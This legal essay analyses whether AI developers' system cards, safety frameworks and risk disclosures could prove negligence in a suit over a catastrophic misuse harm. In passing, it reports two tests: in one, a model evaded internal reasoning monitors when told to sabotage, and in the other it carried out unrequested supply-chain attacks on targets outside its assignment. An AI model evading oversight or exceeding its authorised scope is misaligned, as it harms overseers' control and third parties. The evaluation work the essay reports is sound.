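# AI developers' own risk assessments and safety frameworks as evidence of negligence

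## What a negligence suit must prove, and which documents it would quote

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish a good deal about how those models could do harm. They usually release a new model with a system card, a report on its test results, known risks and safeguards. Several have also adopted a safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or limits on release. The harms these documents discuss include very large ones, such as biological and cyber attacks carried out with a model's help. Anyone who suffered such a harm and sued the developer would quote the documents in court, and the legal question is how much the documents would prove.

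A plaintiff would most likely sue for negligence, the branch of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that makes people pay for injuries they cause by carelessness. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Tort law is mostly state law, built up by judges case by case, and it differs from state to state. California's version matters most for AI developers now, because plaintiffs have brought many of the first chatbot suits there. No court has yet decided a negligence claim over a catastrophic AI harm, so both sides would have to argue from older cases on subjects such as trucks and asbestos.

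### The example case

In a hypothetical case, a developer states in its system card that its new model could meaningfully help people with basic training to reproduce a known biological threat. Its safety framework requires an outside test of the model's safeguards before release, but the developer cuts the test short and releases the model. Months later, a user gets past the safeguards, an attack follows, and the people injured sue the developer for negligence in California. Nobody outside the company yet knows why the test ended early, and even the company doesn't know what the testers would have found if they had finished.

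### What the plaintiffs must prove

Lawyers usually break negligence into four or five elements. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) lists duty, breach, factual and proximate cause, and injury. In California, the judge decides duty. Under the state's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (Judicial Council of California, 2024), jurors decide whether the defendant was negligent, whether the plaintiff was harmed, and whether the negligence was a substantial factor in causing that harm. This split affects how lawyers would use the documents, because the judge considers foreseeability once and the jury considers it twice, with a slightly different meaning each time. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that general kind of harm.

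Duty is the legal obligation to take care. California's default rule favours plaintiffs. Section 1714 of the Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, and a court may make an exception only where public policy clearly supports one. The Supreme Court of California applied that rule in *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), where a truck driver had stopped beside a freeway to eat a snack and a motorist veered off the road, hit the parked trailer and died. The jury put 90 percent of the fault on the motorist and 10 percent on the truck driver, whose employer, a grocery company, argued that it had owed the dead man no duty. The court disagreed, explaining that a judge deciding duty asks whether the general category of conduct is likely enough to lead to that kind of harm, not whether this driver could have foreseen this crash. The court also noted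 that a manager had already told drivers not to make such stops, which suggested that a duty of care would be no great burden.

In the example case, the judge would consider whether releasing a dangerous model with half-tested safeguards is likely enough to result in a user deliberately injuring someone. The developer's lawyers would probably argue hardest that it was not responsible for the user's actions. People ordinarily have no duty to control what a third party does, and in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), which the court discusses in *Cabral*, a woman who had left her key in the ignition of an unlocked car owed no duty to the person a thief then injured with it. The court distinguished that case because the truck driver in *Cabral* had himself put a massive obstacle beside the road. The plaintiffs would compare the developer to the truck driver because it released the model, while the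 developer would compare itself to the car's owner. It is hard to predict which analogy a court would prefer. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that states have taken quite different approaches to a similar question, the liability of gun makers for mass shootings.

States also disagree about whether foreseeability belongs in duty. Steenson (2023) notes that the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law that the American Law Institute adopted in 2010, moves foreseeability from duty to breach. *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (Zipursky, 2009) explains that the drafters made this change because judges were calling harms unforeseeable in order to rule that no duty existed, and so were deciding a question that belongs to the jury. California accepts most of the Restatement's scheme but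 keeps foreseeability as a major factor in duty. Arizona, like the Restatement, leaves foreseeability out of duty, but its supreme court rejected the rest of the scheme in *Quiroz v. Alcoa* (2018) and required the plaintiff to establish a duty in every case.

These differences can decide who wins. In *Kesner v. Superior Court of Alameda County* (2016), the Supreme Court of California held that companies using asbestos owed a duty to members of their workers' households who breathed in fibres from the workers' clothes. Arizona's supreme court found no duty for the same kind of exposure. A system card would therefore be evidence of duty in California but might be useless for proving duty in Arizona, even if it was damaging on other elements of the claim.

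Breach is conduct that falls below the standard of care. Under *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024), jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Foreseeability matters again here, but now it depends on the facts of the case. The Restatement's main factors, which Zipursky quotes from a 2005 draft, are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions against it. Jurors are supposed to weigh these as a reasonable person would have at the time, without hindsight, whether or not the defendant actually foresaw the danger. The drafters add in their comments that reasonable care sometimes includes finding out how likely an injury is. That fits the example case rather well, because a developer that ends a safeguards test early has chosen to know less about the chance of injury.

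Factual causation is difficult to prove in the example case. The usual test is whether the injury would have happened without the careless part of the defendant's conduct. Ramakrishnan discusses a similar problem, in which a plaintiff who proves that a developer skimped on safety testing must still show that proper testing would have prevented the injury, for instance because the developer would then have held the model back or added safeguards. In the example case, stopping the outside testers did not cause the injury if another month of testing would have found nothing.

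Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that this difficulty is a reason to replace negligence with strict liability for AI developers. Ramakrishnan instead expects courts to help the plaintiffs, as they have done before. He cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident then happens, a jury may find that the act caused it. He also cites *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which California's Supreme Court shifted the burden of persuasion on causation to the defendant, partly because of the parties' relative culpability. Neither case involved a crime that came between the defendant's negligence and the harm, so the developer could argue that they don't apply.

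The plaintiffs could avoid some of these problems by alleging that the release was itself a second breach. The causal question would then be whether the attacker could have carried out the attack without this model, using textbooks, search engines or a rival's product. Evidence of uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do with other available tools, would matter a great deal. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the attacker used this model and no other. That is easier when the developer runs the model on its own servers and keeps logs than when it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to copy and run.

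Foreseeability comes up a third time under scope of liability, which California courts still call proximate or legal cause. Under the Restatement, a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct careless. In the standard example, a father gives his child a loaded gun, and the child drops it on somebody's foot. The father is not liable for the foot injury, because the risk that made his conduct careless was that the gun might fire, and an unloaded gun would have caused the same injury. Zipursky observes that a test based on foreseeability alone might make the father liable, since it is foreseeable that a child will drop things.

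In the example case, the injuries are the kind that the safeguards test was meant to prevent, so scope looks like one of the plaintiffs' easier points. If the unfinished test concerned only biological misuse, someone whom the same user had defrauded with the model's help would find scope much harder to prove. The developer would gain little by showing that nobody had predicted the user's particular trick, because, as Choi explains, the question is whether the defendant should have foreseen the general nature of the harm. A third party's misuse can cut off liability, but according to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to allow this only where the defendant could not have foreseen the misuse.

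The last element, damage, is simple to prove for people with physical injuries. There is no claim for carelessness that hurts nobody, and usually none for purely financial loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), quoted in the notes to the Judicial Council of California's instruction, the state's supreme court found no duty to guard against such loss. A restaurant that lost a month's trade during the emergency would probably get no compensation.

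### Negligence and strict products liability

The injured people might add a claim in strict products liability, under which a defendant can be liable even if it took all due care. Such a claim is mainly about whether the product was defective rather than whether its makers were careful, though in practice parts of products liability come close to negligence. Whether an AI model counts as a product is unsettled, and Ramakrishnan finds no state court that has clearly resolved the point even for ordinary software. The plaintiffs' whole case need not depend on the answer. California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025) sets out a claim against the maker or supplier of a product for negligence in designing or supplying it.

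Negligence also covers more situations than products liability, which depends on commercial sale or distribution. On Ramakrishnan's account, products liability therefore misses a model that a developer uses only inside the company, a model whose weights somebody steals, and many open-source releases. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a model that never left the laboratory. Researchers assessing its abilities prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages property on millions of machines. The company has sold nothing, but it may still have been careless. Negligence also suits plaintiffs whose evidence is mostly documents, because the main issue is the developer's behaviour, which the documents largely record.

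### The documents and what plaintiffs want from them

The system card in the example case contains the central admission, which is about help with a known biological threat. Its date shows that the developer had notice, meaning it knew of the risk, before anyone was hurt. The safety framework is more general. In it, a developer sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards, and commits to steps such as the outside test. In a risk report, a developer explains why it considers the residual risk, the risk that remains after it has applied its safeguards, to be acceptable. Plaintiffs would focus on this explanation, because an argument that assumes working safeguards looks weak if nobody finished testing them.

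Outside evaluators from governments, private firms or nonprofit groups write their own reports on the models and safeguards they test. Even an unfinished report could help the plaintiffs if it listed the tests the evaluators still planned to run. Recent statutes in California and New York also require frontier developers to report incidents. A report on an earlier, smaller failure of the same safeguards might help the plaintiffs more than a report on the attack itself, because it would bear on what the developer knew while it still had time to act.

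Internal records are documents a developer never meant to publish, such as test logs, drafts of the system card, emails, and minutes of the meeting where someone approved the release. Plaintiffs obtain them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence. The example case would probably depend on these records. The published framework shows that the developer committed to a test, but only the emails are likely to show whether the test stopped because the testers had run out of useful ideas or because a launch date was approaching.

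The plaintiffs want the jury to infer from the developer's own risk assessments and safety frameworks that it knew of the danger, knew what care the danger required, and did not take that care.

Plaintiffs are already pleading the first. After the November 2026 midterm elections, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco to halt their development of new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Boston 25 News) reports that the groups rely partly on the companies' own alarming statements about their technology. "Defendants know these systems do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions," the groups write in the complaint (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*). These are allegations, and the groups bring them under California's unfair competition law, so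 a judge could rule on the whole suit without deciding whether the companies were negligent.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over the suicide of a teenager who had become dependent on a chatbot, is more relevant. A federal judge in Florida let the negligence claim go ahead, which Fathom, an advocacy group, attributes to the allegation that the developers knew of the product's risks. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, and the parties later agreed to settle, so the plaintiff never had to prove that the developers knew. If she had proved it, she might have been awarded punitive damages, which courts add to compensation when a defendant consciously disregards a serious risk. In the example case, the developer might reply that it knew what its model could do without safeguards but had no reason to expect that anyone would defeat them.

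The safety framework is the main evidence for the second inference. A developer that has made an outside test a condition of release can hardly claim later that it had not thought of such a test or that one was impossible to arrange. It can still argue that it promised more care than the law requires.

To prove the third, the plaintiffs would compare what the developer wrote with what it did. A pending suit against OpenAI over the death of Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old ChatGPT user, includes a similar charge. The plaintiff blames an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing", according to *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions* (Gulf News, 2025). OpenAI said at the time that it was reviewing the filings. Developers may respond as OpenAI did in its answer in *Raine v. OpenAI*, another case over a teenager's suicide, where it cited its testing before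 release and its published safety scorecard as evidence that it had taken reasonable steps. Such documents can therefore help a defendant too. But the developer in the example case could not cite its outside test in this way without having to explain why it had stopped the testers.

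## What developers have said about biological and cyber risk

The admission in the example case is plainer than most of what developers publish. When discussing danger in a real system card, a developer might report a measured result, announce that a model has reached a capability threshold, put the model in a higher category as a precaution, judge the residual risk, or make a claim about its safeguards. These five kinds of statement can appear within a page of each other, but they commit the developer to very different things, so a lawyer would distinguish between them before quoting any.

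### Test scores

Measured results are the narrowest kind of claim, because they state only that a model got a certain score on a certain test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, released with the model on 3 September 2026, contains dozens of them. One test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI set an indicative threshold of 31 percent, about what an expert at the 80th percentile scored, and reports that "Astra exceeded this threshold, scoring 55.78%". OpenAI also ran three other tests of whether the model could help with laboratory work.

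| Test | OpenAI's indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge (know-how that people rarely write down) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra had passed three of the four thresholds. It passed the one for tacit knowledge only on the adjusted score, which counts every refusal as correct because a model may refuse a question it could have answered correctly. OpenAI calls the adjusted score an upper bound on performance. In the same chapter, it calls its evaluations a lower bound on capability, since better prompting or further training might improve the model's results. Both descriptions are fair, and each side's expert could quote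 one of them.

The scores also fall well short of showing harm. Astra answered written questions, and OpenAI only hypothesises that laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a would-be attacker.

OpenAI's cyber tests more closely resemble real attacks. Its experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and they supervised for safety without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. It broke into the core of the operating system within 12 hours. Both attacks used previously unknown flaws. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular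 saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (roughly, one with all its defences in place).

### From precaution to finding at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for the kinds of risk it tracks. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice to create a known severe threat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) puts ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can browse the web and run software, in that category, but states that "we do not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice". OpenAI's reason was that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold and that several small improvements might together have carried this one over it. OpenAI therefore treated the possibility that the model had this ability as serious enough to need stronger safeguards,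 but left open whether it did.

The evidence behind that decision was mixed. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had prepared not to refuse dangerous requests. They thought the model could significantly help graduate students and researchers from other fields. They also thought that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills, and that the model's mistakes could set back someone with partial experience by months. A few weeks later, OpenAI used the same disclaimer, almost word for word, for GPT-5.

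In November 2025, before any of its models had reached High in cyber, OpenAI wrote that it expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". In a separate post, it described planning as though each new model could reach it. The first model it treated as High was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), from February, explains the choice. High in cyber means that a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating an attack from start to finish on a reasonably well-defended target. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's tests for this, but OpenAI describes passing them as "necessary but not sufficient". On two of the three, it did about as well as the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had not treated as High because it was not consistent enough. On the test meant to measure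 consistency, the two models scored 90 and 87 percent. Someone injured through the earlier model could question why OpenAI drew the line between the two.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful when he posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. He presented the high rating as a finding, while the company's system card presents it only as a precaution. Plaintiffs would quote the post, and OpenAI would cite the card in response.

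On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity capability. This statement was based on evidence a few days old, and it would be true of a model that later proved harmless. OpenAI still paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. By 18 August, the company had "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold".

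OpenAI rates a model Critical in cyber if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI does not say explicitly which condition Astra met, though its plain-language summary follows the first. The word "many" needs some support, because OpenAI's own experts describe success against one browser and one operating system, and Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. Irregular also found serious new flaws in phones and cloud databases, which provides some of that support. OpenAI could try to argue in court that it was over-cautious in calling Astra Critical, but that would be awkward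 because it expressed no such doubt in its announcement.

OpenAI's High classification for biology remained a precaution. The company wrote in the Astra card that the test scores meant it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High, and that laboratory studies might change this. But a few paragraphs earlier, the chapter's opening summary describes Astra as reaching "the High level in the Biological and Chemical category" and does not mention precaution.

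### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It meets CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

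Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) covers two configurations of one model. Claude Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners, while Claude Fable 5 is for the public and has extra safeguards for biology and cyber. On CB-1, Anthropic took a precaution much like OpenAI's, saying it was hard to be fully confident but it would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. In September, Anthropic was more definite about the successor, Mythos 5.1, writing "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", which it explains as meaningful help for someone with a basic technical background in making a known weapon. That is about as close as a real developer has come to the admission in the example case. Anthropic adds that it holds "this judgment with some uncertainty", but the previous sentence contains two judgments, that the model meets CB-1 and that it falls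 short of CB-2, and it is unclear which one Anthropic means.

In the June card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The two statements are consistent because CB-2 is about replacing rare experts, and a team that already has its experts can still work faster and fail less often with the model's help. Anthropic thinks the model could materially improve such a team's chances of success, and that it may already be able to replace top experts in a few areas. A model that its developer places below a threshold may therefore still be dangerous.

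Anthropic's strongest evidence on CB-2 came from an exercise with a harmless goal. Six biologists, each paired with someone expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist scored higher than all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility, and the graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. These results are striking, but the evidence is thin because there were only six pairs, they produced only plans on paper, and the 72.5 days is the graders' guess, as there was no control group.

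Anthropic used stronger language when it launched the model and explained to customers why the new safeguards would sometimes block innocent requests. It wrote that the skills of Mythos-class models in cyber and biology "pose a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors". For a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged, again with uncertainty, that the uplift was "limited" for people who could not otherwise develop such weapons. The contrast could matter in court because it makes it harder for Anthropic to dismiss the Mythos warning as something it writes about every model.

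### Residual risk and safeguards

In June, Anthropic described the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty". The comparison with earlier models is the firmest part of that statement. Anthropic gives no figure for "low", and a small chance of an enormous harm might still be a large risk. For known weapons, Anthropic said the mitigations make catastrophic risk low "but still not negligible".

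Anthropic also thought that a determined attempt by a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were making this a priority, or that its model was more exposed than others on the market.

OpenAI's equivalent conclusion, in the language of its own framework, is that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". This wording leaves open how much risk remains and who decided that it was low enough.

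Claims about safeguards are easier to check when they include numbers. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use requests worded to get around a model's training, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. These figures cover only the models' own refusals. For Astra, the share of real attacks that succeed could be lower than 8.5 percent, because classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations, provide additional protection. It could also be higher, because real attackers can try methods that the testers did not think of.

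Some claims establish only that a safeguard exists. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that send high-risk traffic to a less capable model, and explains their purpose but not how often they miss such traffic. Anthropic went further and described breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", based on tests by its own staff and by outsiders. The words in brackets would be strong support for a victim of an attacker who broke those safeguards, if the victim wanted to show that Anthropic knew this could happen, though they would also help Anthropic show that it had not promised too much.

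Part of OpenAI's protection against Astra acting on its own is a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that in adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI adds that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade the monitors.

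Developers also revise these documents after release. On 25 June Anthropic changed its description of alignment risk, the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, from "low" to "very low" in the card's executive summary. It said it was correcting a mismatch with the body of the card. The correction seems ordinary, but the original wording had been public for 16 days, and lawyers in a suit over events in that period would need it.

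### Which version of the model

The alarming findings mostly describe a model that ordinary users could not access. Anthropic ran its biological red-teaming and uplift trials on an early helpful-only version. Requests that trigger Fable 5's biology or cyber classifiers go to an older model or fail. OpenAI says its cyber results for Astra reflect what approved defenders can do with the model, "not the default production configuration". Android Central reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* that the public release handles defensive tasks such as secure code review but blocks the creation of exploits.

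A developer would therefore object that the plaintiff was using tests of a model without safeguards to prove the danger of a model with them. The objection works well against someone hurt by a user who stayed within the safeguards. It is much weaker in the example case, where the user got past them, because he then had something closer to the version tested. How much closer would depend on how he did it. Someone who steals the weights doesn't have to keep getting past the developer's safeguards or avoid losing his account. But a trick that works for one question may fail on the next, and an attacker who relies on tricks for weeks of help with a pathogen has to keep succeeding without the developer noticing and closing his account.

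### What outsiders found

Developers chose most of the tests described so far and paid for many of them. Two outside results are a useful check, and neither fully matches what the companies published.

*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

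Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had described Astra as far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. It had given both models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. The two results can both be right. AISI counted completed attacks, so a more capable model could score worse without being any more inclined to attack. OpenAI also modelled its test on its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July, and a model may behave well in that setting and badly in another. On 9 September, before AISI's figures came out on 28 September, OpenAI had added a caution to the Astra card that an absence of failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

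AISI's result has limits as evidence too. The attack was simulated, and the classifiers OpenAI uses in the released product were off, so 29.2 percent is not an estimate of how often that product would do this. The result also concerns a model acting without instructions, so it would be of little use to plaintiffs like those in the example case, who were deliberately hurt by a user.

The more relevant outside evidence favours the defence. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either language models or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2 percent of those with language models and 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. If the groups were about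 equal in size, that is four people and five people, respectively.

The models may still have helped, because a trial of this size can miss a real difference when so few people in either group succeed. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that novices with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The uncertainty range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit.

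The trial ran from June to August 2025, the summer when OpenAI first put a model in its High category for biology as a precaution. The trial's result is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it had no definitive evidence, and a developer whose model dated from that time could cite it as strong support. It would be weak support for a developer defending a model from late 2026, because the participants used systems that are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer ones.

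### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic has also warned investors about catastrophe. Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file a registration statement with the federal securities regulator that describes the main risks to its business. Anthropic filed an amended one on 10 November 2026. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the four nonprofit groups suing to halt the development of new models quote its phrase about "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident". They also say that Anthropic described this harm as so great that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite it, but this is their paraphrase and should be checked against the filing.

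As the groups present it, the warning describes how large a loss could be but doesn't estimate its likelihood or refer to a particular model. Anthropic could fairly say that companies write such warnings broadly because investors who lose money may sue over a risk the company left out. But a remark about the insurance industry's capacity is more specific than the usual list of risks, and Anthropic made it to people it hoped would buy its shares.

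## Whether a published risk finding makes the harm foreseeable

A company that warns its investors of a possible catastrophe has evidently considered the risk. Plaintiffs might also argue that any harm a developer wrote about in advance was foreseeable for that reason. American courts have rejected versions of this argument, notably in two suits over bombs that terrorists made from fertiliser.

### Foreseeability, notice and probability

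When a California judge decides duty, foreseeability concerns categories of conduct and harm, as in *Cabral*. In *Kesner*, an asbestos case, the court relied partly on federal rules, issued by 1972, that were meant to keep workers from carrying asbestos dust home on their clothes. The rules suggested that people who understood the material already saw the danger. A judge could similarly use system cards as evidence that AI developers saw a danger.

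To decide the scope of liability under section 29 of the Restatement (Third), jurors would start with the injury and compare it with what a careful developer would have worried about before the release.

Notice is narrower than foreseeability because it concerns what this defendant knew or should have known. A harm can be foreseeable to a reasonable person even if the defendant never thought of it, and an unusually anxious engineer might predict a harm that no reasonable person would have planned for.

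A harm can also be foreseeable without being probable. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a drunk driver hit a man in a phone booth beside a busy road, and the man sued the companies responsible for the booth. California's Supreme Court let the case go ahead, explaining that a harm need not be more likely than not, only likely enough that a reasonably thoughtful person would take account of it. A developer therefore can't show that an attack was unforeseeable just by pointing out that it had called the risk low. Anthropic calls the risk for known weapons "low but still not negligible", which is close to describing a risk that a thoughtful person would take into account.

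### The plaintiffs' argument

The argument from the system card to foreseeability runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer described this kind of harm in its system card.
2. It could not have done so without knowing of the risk.
3. Because the developer knew of the risk, the harm was foreseeable.
4. The attacker's crime does not relieve the developer of liability, because a crime like this was the very thing that called for care.

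Whether the developer described this kind of harm depends on how broadly a court defines the category. If the attacker in the example case had basic training and used a known pathogen, the harm closely matches the one described in the card. If he was a virologist who had altered a pathogen to spread faster, the developer could argue that it had never warned of that. Anthropic's separate thresholds for known and new weapons draw a similar distinction. A California court would probably not be persuaded, because the general character of the harm is the same. But if plaintiffs have to define the category as broadly as "misuse of the model", the card adds little to their case, because anyone could have predicted that someone would misuse a chatbot.

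How much a published finding proves about the developer's knowledge depends on the type of statement. A judgment that a model has reached a capability threshold is good evidence of actual knowledge. A precautionary classification, such as OpenAI's for ChatGPT agent, proves only that the company could not rule the capability out. The defence would correctly say that the company knew of its own uncertainty rather than of a danger, but this may not help much, because someone who doesn't know whether a gun is loaded is still expected to handle it as if it were. The precautionary wording helps a developer more in arguing that the harm was unlikely than in arguing that it was unforeseeable.

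Developers might also object that their warnings are generic. That objection fits Anthropic's remarks to investors better than its statements about particular models, which distinguish Claude Sonnet 5 from the Mythos class. The objection may get stronger if every new model is above the threshold, because the warnings will start to look alike, as OpenAI's disclaimers for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 already did. A developer could then more plausibly deny knowing anything special about one model, but it could hardly claim to be unaware of the danger in general.

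### The fertiliser bombs

The plaintiffs in the fertiliser cases lost because they could not show that what the defendants knew made the harm foreseeable. On 26 February 1993, terrorists set off a bomb made from ammonium nitrate, urea and nitric acid under the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the building, sued companies that it said had made the ammonium nitrate and the urea, both of which farmers use as fertiliser.

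The Port Authority had considerable evidence that the companies should have known what people could do with their products. According to the Third Circuit's opinion in *Port Authority of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp.* (1999), the complaint cited an accidental ammonium nitrate explosion that killed 468 people in Texas City, an anti-war bombing at the University of Wisconsin, and attacks abroad. Several European countries had restricted such fertilisers, and Peru had banned the sale of both fertilisers in 1992 after Shining Path guerrillas used them in bombs. A cheap precaution was also available. In 1968 an inventor had patented a way to make ammonium nitrate fertiliser impossible to detonate by adding 5 to 10 percent of another fertiliser, and since 1985 any manufacturer could have used the method for free.

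The trial judge still dismissed the suit before the Port Authority could gather evidence from the companies, and the Third Circuit agreed that the companies owed no duty and did not proximately cause the bombing. It endorsed the trial judge's view that no reasonable jury could find such an attack "anything more than a remote or theoretical possibility".

The court's reasoning about knowledge is the biggest problem for anyone relying on a system card. Under the New Jersey law it applied, a manufacturer is liable for misuse of its product only if the misuse was objectively foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable manufacturer would have expected it given the general experience of the industry. The court held that the companies' alleged awareness of earlier fertiliser bombs was evidence only of what those companies had themselves foreseen, which it called irrelevant. On this view, a developer's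 private fears about its model would not help show that misuse was objectively foreseeable.

Plaintiffs in an AI case have two decent answers. The first is that the industry's general experience now consists largely of what developers have written. OpenAI and Anthropic both treat a model's ability to help people with limited training as a trigger for stronger safeguards, and both have put models in that category. If several competitors publish the same concern, it is no longer confined to one company. Ramakrishnan points out that society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of frontier models, so there may be little other experience to consult.

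New Jersey's rule comes from product cases about misuse and alteration, whereas jurors in a California negligence suit would ask what a reasonably careful person would do in the defendant's situation. Under section 12 of the Restatement (Third), a defendant's superior knowledge is one of the circumstances that jurors take into account, so they would compare a developer that has tested its model for months with a reasonable person who has seen the results.

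The New York half of the decision is harder to answer. There, the Third Circuit relied on cases in which foreseeability made no difference. In one, a customer died after someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules and returned them to a shop's shelves. Tylenol had been poisoned the same way four years earlier, but a federal judge still held that manufacturers have no duty to design their products to frustrate criminal tampering. A court that followed this approach could accept everything in a system card as true and still dismiss the case.

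The companies also won because their fertiliser was harmless until someone altered it. The court treated it as a raw material and the bombing as a use wholly foreign to its purpose. A developer would argue that its model is also harmless by itself, since text doesn't infect anyone and the attacker must still obtain materials and do the laboratory work. But the comparison is imperfect, because a biologist may want almost exactly the same laboratory help as an attacker, while a farmer never wants his fertiliser to explode. The attacker in the example case also got past the safeguards without altering the model. The developer's argument about alteration would be much stronger if it had published the weights and the attacker had retrained the model to remove its refusals.

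The second fertiliser case arose from the 1995 bombing of the Murrah Building in Oklahoma City. Victims sued ICI Explosives, which they said had made the ammonium nitrate in the bomb. They pointed to something resembling a system card, a very specific warning of a truck bomb. According to their complaint, a speaker at a fertiliser industry symposium in the early 1970s had described how someone could load 20 tons of ammonium nitrate onto a lorry and drive it into a town. Two employees of ICI or its group were present, one as chair of the symposium and the other as moderator.

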